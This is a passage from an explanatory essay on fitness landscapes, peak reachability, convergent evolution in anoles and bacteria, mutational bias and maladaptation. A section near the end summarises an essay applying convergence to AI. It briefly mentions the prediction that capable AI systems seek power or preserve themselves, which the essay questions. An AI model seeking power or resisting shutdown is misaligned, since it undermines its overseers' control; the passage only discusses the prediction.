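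The 514 peaks were counted on the smaller network, so comparing them with the 9,400 or so (262,144/28) expected in a random landscape of the full size makes the landscape look smoother than it is. On the full landscape, Li and Zhang counted 4,055 peaks, about 43 percent of the random number. Papkou and colleagues made the opposite mistake when they claimed that a random landscape would have about as many peaks as they found. Li and Zhang point out that that estimate, about 640, applies the 1-in-28 chance to the 18,029 working variants alone. A working variant has a better than 1-in-28 chance of being a peak, because it is fitter than any neighbours that don't work.

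In *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape*, a reanalysis of the same data, Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025) found that the interaction between two mutations often changes with the genetic background. One pair showed reciprocal sign epistasis in 0.7 percent of fit backgrounds and 7.7 percent of unfit ones. This could help explain the easy access, since a population can get round a block that exists only in some backgrounds, unlike the permanent blocks in the NK model. However, the journal assessed the evidence as inadequate, partly because the analysis ignored measurement noise, which can make an interaction seem to change when it doesn't.

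Other bacterial landscapes have been harder to climb. The protein TetR switches off genes by binding to a short stretch of DNA. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) varied eight letters of that stretch and measured how strongly TetR repressed a gene with each version. They found 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 gave stronger repression than the natural sequence. About 20 percent of simulated walks reached one of those 58.

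That experiment measured repression, and the strongest repression is not always best for the bacterium. Westmann and colleagues also had good data for only 27 percent of the 65,536 possible sequences. They could compare each sequence with only about a third of its 24 neighbours on average, so some of the apparent peaks probably have better neighbours that are missing from the data. In their data, 12 percent of genotypes were peaks, compared with the 4 percent expected in a complete House-of-Cards landscape of this kind. They made a fairer comparison by shuffling the measured values among the same sequences, which produced about 2,700 peaks.

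The same team studied binding sites for CRP, Fis and IHF, three proteins that each control many genes, in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner, 2026). Between 10 and 15 percent of walks reached a peak stronger than the natural site, which was still almost three times the rate on shuffled versions of the same landscapes.

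### Large basins and likely endpoints

Papkou and colleagues said their walks succeeded because higher peaks had larger basins. Li and Zhang object that this is true of landscapes in general and doesn't make high peaks likely endpoints. They compared the full DHFR landscape with five others, including a yeast RNA gene, a coronavirus spike protein and a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone. On every one, higher peaks tended to have larger basins, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.97. But the chance that a walk from a random start ended in the top 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 percent. The fluorescent protein had the strongest correlation but the lowest chance.

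A genotype belongs to a peak's basin if at least one uphill path leads from it to the peak. If the genotype has ten uphill neighbours and only one of them leads to the high peak, a population that picks among them at random has a 10 percent chance of reaching that peak, even though the genotype is in its basin. The same genotype can also be in the basins of many low peaks.

The table puts the bacterial results side by side. The definitions of a high peak differ, so the rows compare only loosely.

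| Landscape | Peaks | High peaks, as a share of all peaks | Walks that end on a high peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DHFR, connected network | 514 | 14% | 76.5% |
| DHFR, all measured genotypes | 4,055 | 14% | 69.1% |
| TetR binding site | 2,092 | 3% | 20% |
| CRP binding site | 2,154 | 2.8% | 10% |
| Fis binding site | 2,312 | 7.4% | 15% |
| IHF binding site | 2,453 | 8.1% | 13% |

In every case, walks found high peaks more often than the share of such peaks would suggest, but the advantage ranged from 1.6-fold for IHF to about sevenfold for TetR. Some advantage arises even in House-of-Cards landscapes, where fitness values are random. Li and Zhang found that about 25 percent of walks in these landscapes ended in the top 14 percent of peaks.

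Li and Zhang identify ruggedness as a major influence on whether a search reaches a high peak. As they raised σ from 0.5 to 10 in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, the chance of reaching the top 14 percent of peaks fell from 96.3 to 26.4 percent. In a statistical model of these landscapes, ruggedness had about 63 times as much weight as the correlation between height and basin size. That ratio is probably unreliable, because the correlation weakens as ruggedness grows, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Searches on the measured landscapes generally did about as well as searches on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of the same size and ruggedness, or worse. So the DHFR result isn't evidence that living things are unusually easy to improve.

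This is compatible with the view that ruggedness predicts access poorly, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and Zhang varied the noise within one family of small landscapes and recorded where walks ended. Srivastava and colleagues compared different families with many sites and checked whether any uphill path existed. More noise can make walks worse within a family even if the number of peaks is a poor guide across families.

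Measurement error also tends to add false peaks, so Li and Zhang's figures may be too pessimistic. They warn that real genomes have vastly more sites than any measured landscape, so they don't know how far their findings apply outside the laboratory.

### Weighting peaks by how often populations reach them

Since neither the number of peaks nor the size of their basins settles where populations end up, Srivastava and colleagues propose a measure based on the endpoints themselves. They call it navigational ruggedness:

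R = 1 − Σ P(peak) × f(peak).

The sum runs over all peaks. P is a peak's reachability, and f is its fitness divided by that of the highest peak. R is zero if every population reaches the highest peak, and it grows as more populations stop at lower ones.

The reciprocal sign epistasis column in the first table gives a landscape with two peaks, ab at 1.0 and AB at 1.3. Their relative heights are 0.769 and 1. Suppose a population is equally likely to start at any of the four genotypes. If it starts on a peak, it stays there. If it starts at Ab or aB, both of its neighbours are fitter, so a random uphill step takes it to each peak half the time. Each peak therefore has a reachability of one half, and

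R = 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.769) = 0.115.

If the population always takes the fittest available mutation instead, it reaches AB from three of the four starting points, and R falls to 0.058. If it always starts at ab, it never leaves, and R is 0.231. The adaptive basins are the same in all three cases, and each basin contains three of the four genotypes. So R depends on where a population starts and which uphill steps it takes, even on the same landscape.

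Srivastava and colleagues tried the measure on simulated landscapes with four sites and four letters. In most types of landscape, the number of peaks and the share of genotypes outside the highest peak's basin correlated only weakly with the measure. They also designed a landscape where low peaks have large basins, and there the average peak height made navigation look easier than it was.

The measure requires the height and reachability of every peak, which nobody can get for a whole genome. It also depends on the fitness scale. Adding 1 to every fitness value in the example would lower R from 0.115 to 0.065 without changing any of the uphill paths.

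### A good peak or one particular peak

R measures how high populations end up, but not whether they reach the same peak. On the DHFR landscape, a population has about a three in four chance of reaching some high peak, but its chance of reaching one chosen in advance averages only about 1 percent, because there are 74 high peaks.

Papkou and colleagues checked how much of this came from differences in starting point. They ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 genotypes. Walks from the same genotype typically ended on about 30 different high peaks, with an average of 36 percent of walks ending on the most common one. For about a fifth of the starting genotypes, no walk reached a high peak.

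*Fitness Trade-Offs in the Evolution of Dihydrofolate Reductase and Drug Resistance* found more predictable outcomes for the malaria parasite's version of the enzyme. Its simulated populations all started from the wild type and ended on one of three peaks, with 88 percent reaching the same one. Another 5 percent reached a peak with no measurable difference in resistance from the first, and the remaining 7 percent stopped at a lower one.

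The beta-lactamase landscape that Weinreich and colleagues studied differs from the DHFR landscape in a similar way. It has few open paths, so evolution has to repeat itself, whereas the many overlapping basins in the DHFR landscape let evolution succeed often but unpredictably.

Differences between equally good peaks can matter later. Papkou and colleagues give the example of a chemically modified form of trimethoprim. Some of the mutations on the high peaks they found also protect against the modified drug, but at least one doesn't. A population that resists trimethoprim may therefore be vulnerable to the modified drug, depending on which peak it reached.

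### Crossing a valley

How easily genetic drift carries a population across a valley depends on the population's size. In a standard model that Servajean and Bitbol (2023), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, use, a single mutant with relative advantage s eventually takes over a population of N individuals with probability

P = [1 − 1/(1 + s)] / [1 − 1/(1 + s)ᴺ].

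A harmful mutation has a negative s. A mutation that lowers fitness by 1 percent takes over a population of 100 about 0.6 percent of the time, not far below the 1 percent for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about 1 in 2.3 million. Fitness valleys that a small population drifts across can therefore stop a large one, at least if mutations arise one at a time.

Drift also pushes populations off good peaks, so it is most useful early on. Servajean and Bitbol found that populations of some intermediate size often reached the highest first peaks, mainly on landscapes with few peaks. In the long run, larger populations had higher average fitness, though a very large one may take extremely long to find the best peak. In their 2026 study of CRP, Fis and IHF, Westmann and colleagues found that 18 to 21 percent of simulated populations of 100 reached high peaks, compared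 with 10 to 15 percent at the size typical of *E. coli*. For TetR the gain was smaller and appeared only at 100,000 individuals, where 25 percent succeeded, compared with 20 percent at both 100 and 100 million.

Wright expected divided populations to do better. Schulz, Tan and colleagues, in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (2025), found a related benefit on a landscape of 1,024 antibody variants. When they limited migration in their simulations, a peak that had blocked the way could become a stepping stone to the best genotype. The landscape also had one mutation that changed the effects of nearly all the others, which made it more rugged but improved access to the best genotype. They found much less success on model landscapes whose ruggedness was spread evenly.

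Large populations can also cross a valley by what biologists call stochastic tunnelling. The harmful single mutants never take over, but a few are usually around, and one of them may acquire the second mutation before its line dies out. The fitter double mutant can then spread directly. Suppose the two peaks are ab and AB, and each single mutation lowers fitness by 1 percent and arises in 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of births, the rate that Papkou and colleagues use for a site in *E. coli*. Mutation and selection then balance when each type of single mutant makes up 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ of the population. In a population of 100 million, that is about two cells of each type, and a double mutant appears about once in a billion generations. Many of those double mutants die out by chance.

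The frequency of double mutants grows in proportion to the population size and to the square of the mutation rate, so a hundredfold higher mutation rate produces them 10,000 times as often. Deeper valleys slow tunnelling because they contain fewer single mutants. Srivastava and colleagues report that, for a given mutation rate, tunnelling becomes the main way across a valley above a critical population size. Similar thresholds exist for valleys that take more than two mutations to cross.

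Recombination helps a population climb a peak by bringing together useful mutations that arose in different individuals, but it hinders escape from the peak by breaking up the combinations that would allow it. Suppose the table's AB mutant, with its 30 percent advantage, appears in a population where nearly everyone else is ab and all reproduction is sexual. If the two genes sort independently, the mutant leaves only half as many AB offspring as it would by cloning itself. The number of AB individuals is then multiplied by 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 each generation, so AB dies out. If the genes are close together on a chromosome and separate in only 10 percent of offspring, the factor is 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17, and AB can spread. Recombination can therefore speed up adaptation on a rugged landscape if genes that depend on one another usually stay together.

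Extra mutational dimensions provide detours, like the one through C in the earlier example. A genotype may look like a peak only because the experiment left out the site or letter that offers a way past it. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* reports such detours in a bacterial protein, though most simulated populations used only a few of the open paths. These detours support Pigliucci's worry about drawings of hills. On the DHFR landscape, however, Papkou and colleagues found that detours played no major role, because high peaks already had plenty of direct routes.

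Srivastava and colleagues report that in Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, allowing more letters at each site increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak. But the number of paths to other peaks grew faster, so a population became less likely to reach the highest one. The genetic code also removes some detours, because a single DNA change can turn an amino acid into only some of the others.

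If many mutations have no effect on fitness, a population can drift along a plateau until it finds a way up, but the plateau may be so large that the population never finds one. In one simulated landscape of developing body shapes, 68 percent of walks ended on a local peak, and the other 32 percent were still wandering after a million steps.

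## What convergent evolution shows about reliable search

The measured fitness landscapes cover a few sites in a gene or a short stretch of DNA, and nobody can map the landscape of a whole organism such as a lizard. But biologists can compare what evolved in separate lineages. If several lineages reached the same result independently, that is some evidence that evolution reaches it reliably.

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Sharks and dolphins, for example, have similar bodies although their distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Many biologists call it parallel evolution when the lineages started out alike. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) uses "convergent" for both because the boundary is often unclear.

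Species can also be alike because they inherited a trait from a common ancestor. All chameleons share their distinctive features for this reason, so those features count as evolving only once, no matter how many species have them. To tell inheritance from convergence, biologists place the species on a family tree and work out which traits their ancestors probably had. If the short-legged lizards on two islands each descend from long-legged ancestors, short legs probably evolved twice. The same reconstruction shows how similar the starting points were, which distinguishes parallel evolution from convergence in the narrow sense.

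Species that evolve similar forms independently may do so by chance. Suppose 100 species each evolve one of 1,000 equally likely body types at random. They form 4,950 pairs, so about five pairs will match by luck. A biologist who looks only at those pairs will seem to have strong evidence of convergence. To test for this, biologists can measure every species, simulate evolution on the same family tree without any tendency towards shared forms, and check whether the real species match more often than the simulated ones.

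### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life depended on details that could easily have been different. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so a trivial early change can alter everything that follows. If the tape of life were rewound and replayed a million times, Gould wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again."

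Gould described his thought experiment about replaying the history of life in two ways, as the philosopher John Beatty pointed out. In one version the replay starts from identical conditions, and in the other somebody changes a small detail first. Biologists have since tried both, by evolving identical populations side by side and by moving populations with different histories into the same environment.

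Simon Conway Morris, also a palaeontologist, took the opposite view in *Life's Solution* (2003): "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." On this view, physics and geometry allow only a few good ways to swim fast or catch light, and selection keeps finding them. Carnivorous pitcher plants, for example, evolved in several unrelated genera that grow in bright, waterlogged places with poor soil. Some who hold this view expect life on Earth-like planets to resemble ours.

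Blount and colleagues suggest testing that idea in New Zealand, where the only native land mammals are bats. Evolution there produced an ecosystem unlike any other, with kiwis, flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that forages on the ground. They also point out that it is easy to list forms that evolved only once, such as elephants, chameleons and the platypus.

In a comment under Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013), the biologist Kevin de Queiroz pointed out that Gould and Conway Morris were partly talking about targets of different sizes. Gould doubted that particular species or specific traits such as human self-awareness would evolve again, but he did not deny that photosynthetic organisms and others that eat them would. Luke Mahler, who studies lizards, replied that Gould had applied his argument much more widely, including to fairly recent mammals and birds. Mahler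 thought Gould would have predicted less convergence than Caribbean lizards show.

### Lizards on four islands

Anoles are small lizards that have been diversifying for tens of millions of years on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Biologists recognise six body types, called ecomorphs, each suited to a different part of the vegetation. Twig anoles, for example, have short legs and grasping tails and move slowly. The twig anoles of different islands are not close relatives, although even experienced biologists struggle to tell them apart.

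Mahler, Ingram and colleagues checked whether this holds for the anoles as a whole or only for the famous lookalikes in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013). Mahler measured 100 of the 119 species on these islands, according to *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution* (Yong, 2013). The traits included body, tail and leg length and the number of sticky toe pads, all of which affect survival.

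They then ran two tests. For every species they found the most similar species on another island, and the average distance between such neighbours was much smaller than in simulations of chance evolution. They also fitted a model in which a trait x wanders at random but is pulled towards an optimum θ:

dx = α(θ − x)dt + σdW.

Here α is the strength of the pull, and σdW is the random part. Different branches of the family tree can have different optima. As Mahler, Ingram and colleagues explain in *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*, the method finds the optima from the data, so researchers don't have to specify beforehand which lizards converged. Unrelated lineages moved to the same optimum far more often than simulations without shared optima predicted.

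The match between islands is incomplete. Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Cuba has a group of snail-crushing anoles that look like chameleons, and Hispaniola has one that lives in leaf litter. Neither has a counterpart elsewhere. The ecomorphs account for about 80 percent of the species, according to *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance*.

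How many of the six types count as convergent also depends on the statistic used. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* found significant convergence in five, all except trunk anoles. Another measure reported alongside it supports only four, and a third supports three, including trunk anoles.

The four islands have similar climates and plants, so their adaptive landscapes probably have similar peaks. Convergence is less consistent elsewhere. Poe and Anderson (2019), in *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards*, sorted 336 species from the islands and the American mainland by nine traits and found that body types tended to occur in only one of the two regions. Zelditch (2017), in *Rare ecomorphological convergence on a complex adaptive landscape*, found little convergence in the jaws of squirrels. Jaws of different shapes can perform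 equally well and one jaw can handle several diets, so squirrels with the same diet need not evolve the same jaw. Zelditch suggests that convergence may depend on a simple landscape with a limited set of niches.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

Bacteria, unlike lizards, can be returned to their ancestral state and evolved again. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone, and they have grown since then in identical flasks with a little glucose. The laboratory freezes a sample of each population every 500 generations and can revive it later. Blount and colleagues describe the results after more than 65,000 generations.

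| Result | Populations, out of 12 |
| --- | --- |
| Much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells | 12 |
| Much higher mutation rate | 6 |
| Growth on citrate in the presence of oxygen | 1 |

Many of the populations acquired useful mutations in the same genes, though the DNA changes were rarely identical, and each population's full set of mutations is unique. Their fitness in the flasks is similar but not identical, which suggests that they are climbing different fitness peaks. Their fitness differs considerably on other foods.

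Citrate was in every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally can't grow on it when oxygen is present. One population gained the ability after more than 31,000 generations, and its numbers then rose several-fold. Either the ability came from an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it required earlier mutations that this population happened to have.

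Blount and colleagues tested this by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replaying its evolution thousands of times. The ability evolved again only in populations that started from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. So by then the population had probably acquired at least one mutation that made the ability easier to evolve.

Later work complicated this account. Growing on citrate would have helped the original ancestor slightly, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading at the time and would have outcompeted any citrate-eaters. Those mutations then made growth on citrate harmful. Further mutations, some of which seem to have been adaptations to a waste product of glucose, made it slightly useful again. By then, no strongly beneficial mutations were spreading through the population, so the first weak citrate-eaters survived long enough to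 improve.

The 12 populations started from the same genotype in the same conditions, so the share that evolved a trait is a direct estimate of how likely a population is to evolve it within 65,000 generations. All 12 evolved higher fitness. Only one evolved citrate use, which is compatible with any probability from about 0.2 to 38 percent.

Selection can also erase differences left by history. Michael Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each, and fed them maltose instead of glucose. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but 1,000 generations later their descendants were nearly equal. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species and found this result fairly typical. Fitness is the most repeatable, while traits and especially mutations vary more, and populations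 are less likely to converge the longer they have been apart.

### Alternative histories of a protein

Starr, Picton and Thornton (2017), in *Alternative evolutionary histories in the sequence space of an ancient protein*, counted some of the routes that evolution didn't take. They reconstructed an ancestor of the receptors through which steroid hormones control genes. The ancestral protein attached to one short DNA sequence, and a descendant evolved to attach to a different one. The team varied four amino acids in the part of the ancestral protein that recognises DNA. With 20 options at each position, this gave 160,000 combinations.

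More than 800 of these performed the new function at least as well as the version that evolved, using a variety of chemical mechanisms. All of them depended on earlier mutations elsewhere in the protein that didn't themselves improve the new function. Citrate use in Lenski's bacteria also depended on such mutations. Some of the alternatives could rely on different earlier mutations from the ones that occurred in history. Starr and colleagues concluded that if evolution had started from a different sequence with the old function, it would probably have reached a different sequence with the new one.

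### Repeated evolution and narrow targets

It is tempting to argue that since evolution found a trait many times, and the trait makes up a tiny share of all possibilities, search must be good at hitting narrow targets. The receptor shows one difficulty with this argument. Finding one specified combination of the four amino acids takes about 17 bits of selection, but finding any of the 800 takes fewer than 8. If evolution produced the new function ten times, each time with a different sequence, it would have hit the easier target ten times and perhaps never the harder one. (Both figures take the rest of the protein for granted. Among all possible proteins the function is much rarer.)

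The same applies to visible traits. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings have different structures and work differently in the air. Whether this counts as one result reached three times or as three results depends on how broadly we define the target. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, converged on extracting grubs from wood but evolved different body parts for doing it. The woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue, and the aye-aye uses its chiselling teeth and a long thin finger.

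People also notice the repeats and not the failures. Blount and colleagues give the example of sabre teeth, which evolved at least three times among the Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs) and once each in two other groups of mammals. Five successes would be a success rate of 50 percent if ten lineages had faced conditions that favoured sabre teeth, but only 1 percent if 500 had. Biologists rarely know how many lineages faced such conditions, so a list of convergent traits is weak evidence of how reachable those traits are. The anole study is more informative because it includes the species that didn't converge, and the bacterial data are better still because they include every attempt.

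A trait that evolved only once may still have been easy for evolution to reach. According to an exchange under the LessWrong post *Contingency*, the first lineage to evolve a trait may take over the niche and leave no room for a second.

Lineages that converge are often related, so they are not independent trials. Blount and colleagues find that close relatives evolve in similar ways more often than distant ones, and more often through the same genes. Close relatives inherited similar genes and ways of developing, and sometimes the mutations that selection later favoured. Dolph Schluter, an evolutionary biologist commenting on the anole study for Yong, called it one of the best demonstrations that evolution repeats itself, "at least when beginning with similar ancestral material". Evolution may be quite predictable within a group of related lineages even though their shared starting point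 was an accident.

Convergence is therefore good evidence that selection can reach some broad functional targets from some starting points. It is much weaker evidence that a search can reach a target someone picks in advance, or that it can succeed from a different starting point.

### Bias in the supply of variation

Repeated evolution may also owe less to selection than it seems, because mutation produces some forms more often than others. For instance, vastly more RNA sequences fold into some shapes than into others. The shapes with more sequences are more likely to arise by mutation, and if one keeps appearing first, it may keep evolving even when a better shape exists.

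Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked out how long a population waits for a new form. If the population is diverse, the median waiting time is

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ),

where N is the number of individuals, L the length of the genome, μ the mutation rate per letter and φ the probability that a mutation of the current form produces the new one. A form that is a thousand times rarer among mutations takes a thousand times as long to appear. The formula changes for a population in which everyone is nearly identical, but the waiting time is still proportional to 1/φ.

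They tested this on RNA molecules of 20 letters, which fold into 11,219 shapes. Starting from one common shape, their simulated population found the most frequent alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After 2 billion generations, it still had not found 42 percent of the shapes one mutation away from some sequence that folds into the starting shape. They estimated that finding all of them would take more than 10¹³ generations, so the waiting times span ten orders of magnitude.

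In a smaller example with 12 letters, two new shapes were fitter than the old one. A mutation produced one of them, the common shape, with probability 0.067 and the other, the rare shape, with probability 0.0015, about 45 times less often. In a population of 1,000, the common shape was much more likely to take over even when the rare one was much fitter. No single mutation led from one new shape to the other, so once the common shape took over, the population was on a local peak.

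The common shape had a fitness advantage of 0.2 percent. When mutations are rare, a form's chance of being the first to take over depends on how often it arises multiplied by its chance of spreading once it has. By a rough calculation using the standard formula for this kind of population, the rare shape would need an advantage of about 10 percent to have an equal chance of taking over first. This estimate is probably too low, because a nearly uniform population tends to produce the common shape in bursts, which gives it several chances to spread in quick succession.

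Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that the forms evolution commonly produces tend to be simple. A short computer program can print a pattern of a thousand digits, such as 0101 repeated, so someone typing at random is far more likely to produce the program than the digits. Similarly, a symmetrical structure reuses the same parts, so it needs fewer genetic instructions, and the rest of the genome can vary without disrupting it.

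One study simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles, as a simple model of protein complexes. Selection favoured shapes made of exactly 16 tiles and treated all 13,079,255 of these as equally fit. Only 17 of them have one of the two highest degrees of symmetry, yet those 17 made up about 30 percent of the outcomes. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles, but not their symmetry. Random genomes produced the 16-tile shapes in much the same proportions without any selection.

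The share of acceptable outcomes therefore depends on whether one counts shapes or genomes. The 17 shapes are about a millionth of all 16-tile shapes, so someone counting shapes would expect evolution almost never to produce one, whereas counting genomes gives roughly the right odds.

Natural molecules follow a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues looked at 34,287 known protein complexes and found that the most common arrangements of six units were simple and highly symmetrical. For natural RNA molecules of 30 letters, a shape's frequency in a database correlated at 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. Selection may also favour some simple shapes, but it would be a strange coincidence if it produced the same ranking as random sampling.

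The anoles are harder to judge. *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* found a lot of genetic variation in limb length in all the anoles it examined, and much of the divergence between species is in limb length. The ecomorphs may therefore have evolved repeatedly because this variation was plentiful, but according to the paper, it is equally plausible that selection was the ultimate cause. In *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton of Greater Antillean Anolis*, Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea, that young lizards grow differently in different habitats and evolution then makes those differences hereditary. They found that the habitat's effect on growth varied between species and didn't consistently help the lizards move better, which counts against the idea.

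Populations can reach high peaks even when supply is biased. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, gave each form a random fitness and calculated how often a connected set of genotypes with the same form would be a peak. The probability is 1/(ε + 1) for a set that borders ε other forms, which matches the result for single genotypes in the House-of-Cards model. Large sets usually border many forms, so a common form is rarely a peak, but when it is a peak, it tends to be a high one. In their RNA simulations, populations reached high peaks more often than the number of such peaks would suggest.

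Those simulations ran until each population reached a peak, however long that took, whereas Schaper and Louis were concerned with forms that never appear in the time available. A population may therefore be able to move on from a common form eventually, but not in the time it actually has. Johnston and colleagues also acknowledge that the bias probably matters less for traits that depend on many genes, because mutations can change those traits in most directions. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found the same bias toward simplicity in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer grows from a few "genes", but notes that this bias will be much harder to demonstrate in real bodies.

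### What convergence suggests about AI

Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, propose using convergent traits to predict what advanced AI will be like. They imagine alien scientists who could infer some of the physics of water from the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins. Similarly, traits that keep appearing in animals, cultures and technologies might reveal selection pressures that also act on AI.

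The essay calls the range of conditions under which a pressure applies its basin. (This is looser than the adaptive basin of a fitness peak.) For the shark's shape, those conditions include hunting fish at speed and having a backbone, since squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look quite different. To predict whether AI systems will develop a trait, we therefore need to know what the trait depended on in animals and whether AI systems meet the same conditions. The essay acknowledges that this is often hard to work out.

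The essay's examples support the proposal unevenly. By the essay's count, multicellular life evolved independently at least 11 times, which is good evidence of convergence in biology. The essay suggests that this happened because specialisation is beneficial, which also drives division of labour in economies, and that groups of AI systems might come together in a similar way. But it adds that specialisation is less favoured if single individuals can easily grow more capable or if coordination is difficult. AI developers can scale up a single model, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either groups of AI systems or a single one.

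The essay's examples of intelligent animals are primates, apes, corvids (the crow family), cetaceans (whales and dolphins) and elephants. Apes are primates, so these are at most four separate cases, and all four lineages inherited a vertebrate brain. The essay notes that all are social and suggests that competition to understand other minds may have driven the evolution of greater intelligence. Testing that would also require counting social animals that did not become intelligent and solitary ones that did. Octopuses, for example, mostly live alone, and many biologists consider them intelligent.

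The essay makes weaker claims about its other two traits, agency and sentience. It describes agency, meaning behaviour that an observer can predict from goals, as only somewhat convergent. Most animals depend heavily on instinct and habit, perhaps because pursuing goals consistently takes a lot of information processing. It calls its remarks on sentience highly speculative. It also warns that common predictions about AI, such as that almost any capable system will seek power or try to preserve itself, assume a convergence that may not extend to AI. None of the four examples compares trained AI systems with animals, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for supporting them.

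*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, applies the same framework to concepts and draws on evidence from neural networks. Networks trained on photographs learn to recognise apples much as people do. But carefully chosen, tiny changes to the pixels can make such a network classify an image as a toaster when a person still sees an apple. In an experiment by Fort and colleagues, networks that had to classify an image consistently at several resolutions were much harder to fool. Getting them to classify a cloud as a mountain meant adding a dark outline and snow, which also made the image look more like a mountain to people. The ordinary networks had classified natural photographs as people do without learning quite the same concepts, and a change in the training setup brought their concepts closer to human ones. The post leaves open whether the concept of goodness is as fragile.

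## Why some traits stay maladapted

Selection has produced some traits many times, but others have apparently stayed poorly adapted for hundreds of millions of years. A trait that looks badly designed may still be the best available, so a claim of bad design needs a clear test.

A trait is maladapted if it lowers fitness compared with an alternative that someone can specify. *Conservation through the lens of (mal)adaptation* gives the example of two populations, one whose members leave an average of 1.0 descendants each in the next generation and one whose members leave 0.8. The second population is maladapted relative to the first, and also in absolute terms because it is shrinking.

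A population can thrive and still be maladapted relative to another population. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady, Bolnick and colleagues, 2019) describes butterflies that moved onto a new host plant where logging and fire had cleared the land. Their fitness rose because the plants lived longer in the clearings. But they still did worse on the plant than butterflies brought in from nearby undisturbed land, where the population had adapted to the plant.

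The imported butterflies prove that a better variant exists, but a convincing case for maladaptation also has to explain why selection hasn't produced it. *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* notes that the biologist George Williams called adaptation "a special and onerous concept". He wanted biologists to use it only where they had to. Maladaptation calls for the same caution, because imagining a better organ doesn't show that any mutation could produce it, or that its owner would leave more offspring.

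Brady and colleagues use a simple formula to sort the causes. If θ is the best value of some trait, an individual with value x has fitness

W(x) = W_max exp(−(x − θ)²/ω),

where W_max is the fitness at the best value and ω sets the width of the peak. Suppose the trait has a standard deviation of 1, ω is 8 and W_max is 1.2. If the average individual is exactly at the best value, the population's mean fitness is 1.07, because most individuals still miss by a little. If the average is one standard deviation off, mean fitness is 0.97 and the population shrinks. It also shrinks if the average is perfect but a poorer environment lowers W_max to 1.1.

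A population's average trait can be wrong, the spread of its traits can be wrong, or the fitness peak can be too low. Each problem can come from a change in the population, a change in the environment or a feedback between them, so Brady and colleagues list nine causes. A low peak differs from the other two problems because no better variant exists for selection to favor.

### Causes of maladaptation

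**Inherited layout.** A giraffe's left recurrent laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the whole neck, passes under the aorta near the heart and climbs back up to the larynx, a detour of several metres that ends not far from where it began. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short route to the gills, behind one of the arteries that supply them. As the necks of fishes' land-living descendants lengthened and the heart moved into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. A slightly longer nerve worked at every stage, but no series of small, useful changes would move it to the other side of the artery.

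A laryngeal nerve can work without the detour. In up to about 1 percent of people, the right-hand nerve runs straight to the larynx because the artery it normally loops around developed differently. But these people also have an abnormal artery, which sometimes presses on the gullet. Biologists also infer the harm of the giraffe's detour from anatomy rather than from counts of offspring. The nerve is therefore strong evidence that history restricts what selection can build, but weaker evidence that the detour greatly reduces fitness.

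**A changing environment.** Populations fall behind when the environment changes too abruptly, when it keeps changing, or when they lack heritable variation in the right traits. In an evolutionary trap, a cue that used to lead animals to a good choice now leads them to a bad one. Martin Schlaepfer and colleagues drew attention to such traps in 2002. A famous example is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like the females but larger. When Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz put bottles out on open ground in the early 1980s, males soon flew in and mounted them. Artificial light creates a similar trap by attracting insects to lay their eggs in poor habitat. In a study that Brady and colleagues summarise, broad-spectrum light was the main cause, and the colour of the light affected how strongly it attracted the insects.

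The better alternative is obvious in these cases, since a male that ignored bottles would waste less time. Whether selection can produce such males depends on whether any of them inherit a tendency to ignore bottles. (Human tastes for sugar and fat are often described as a trap of the same kind.)

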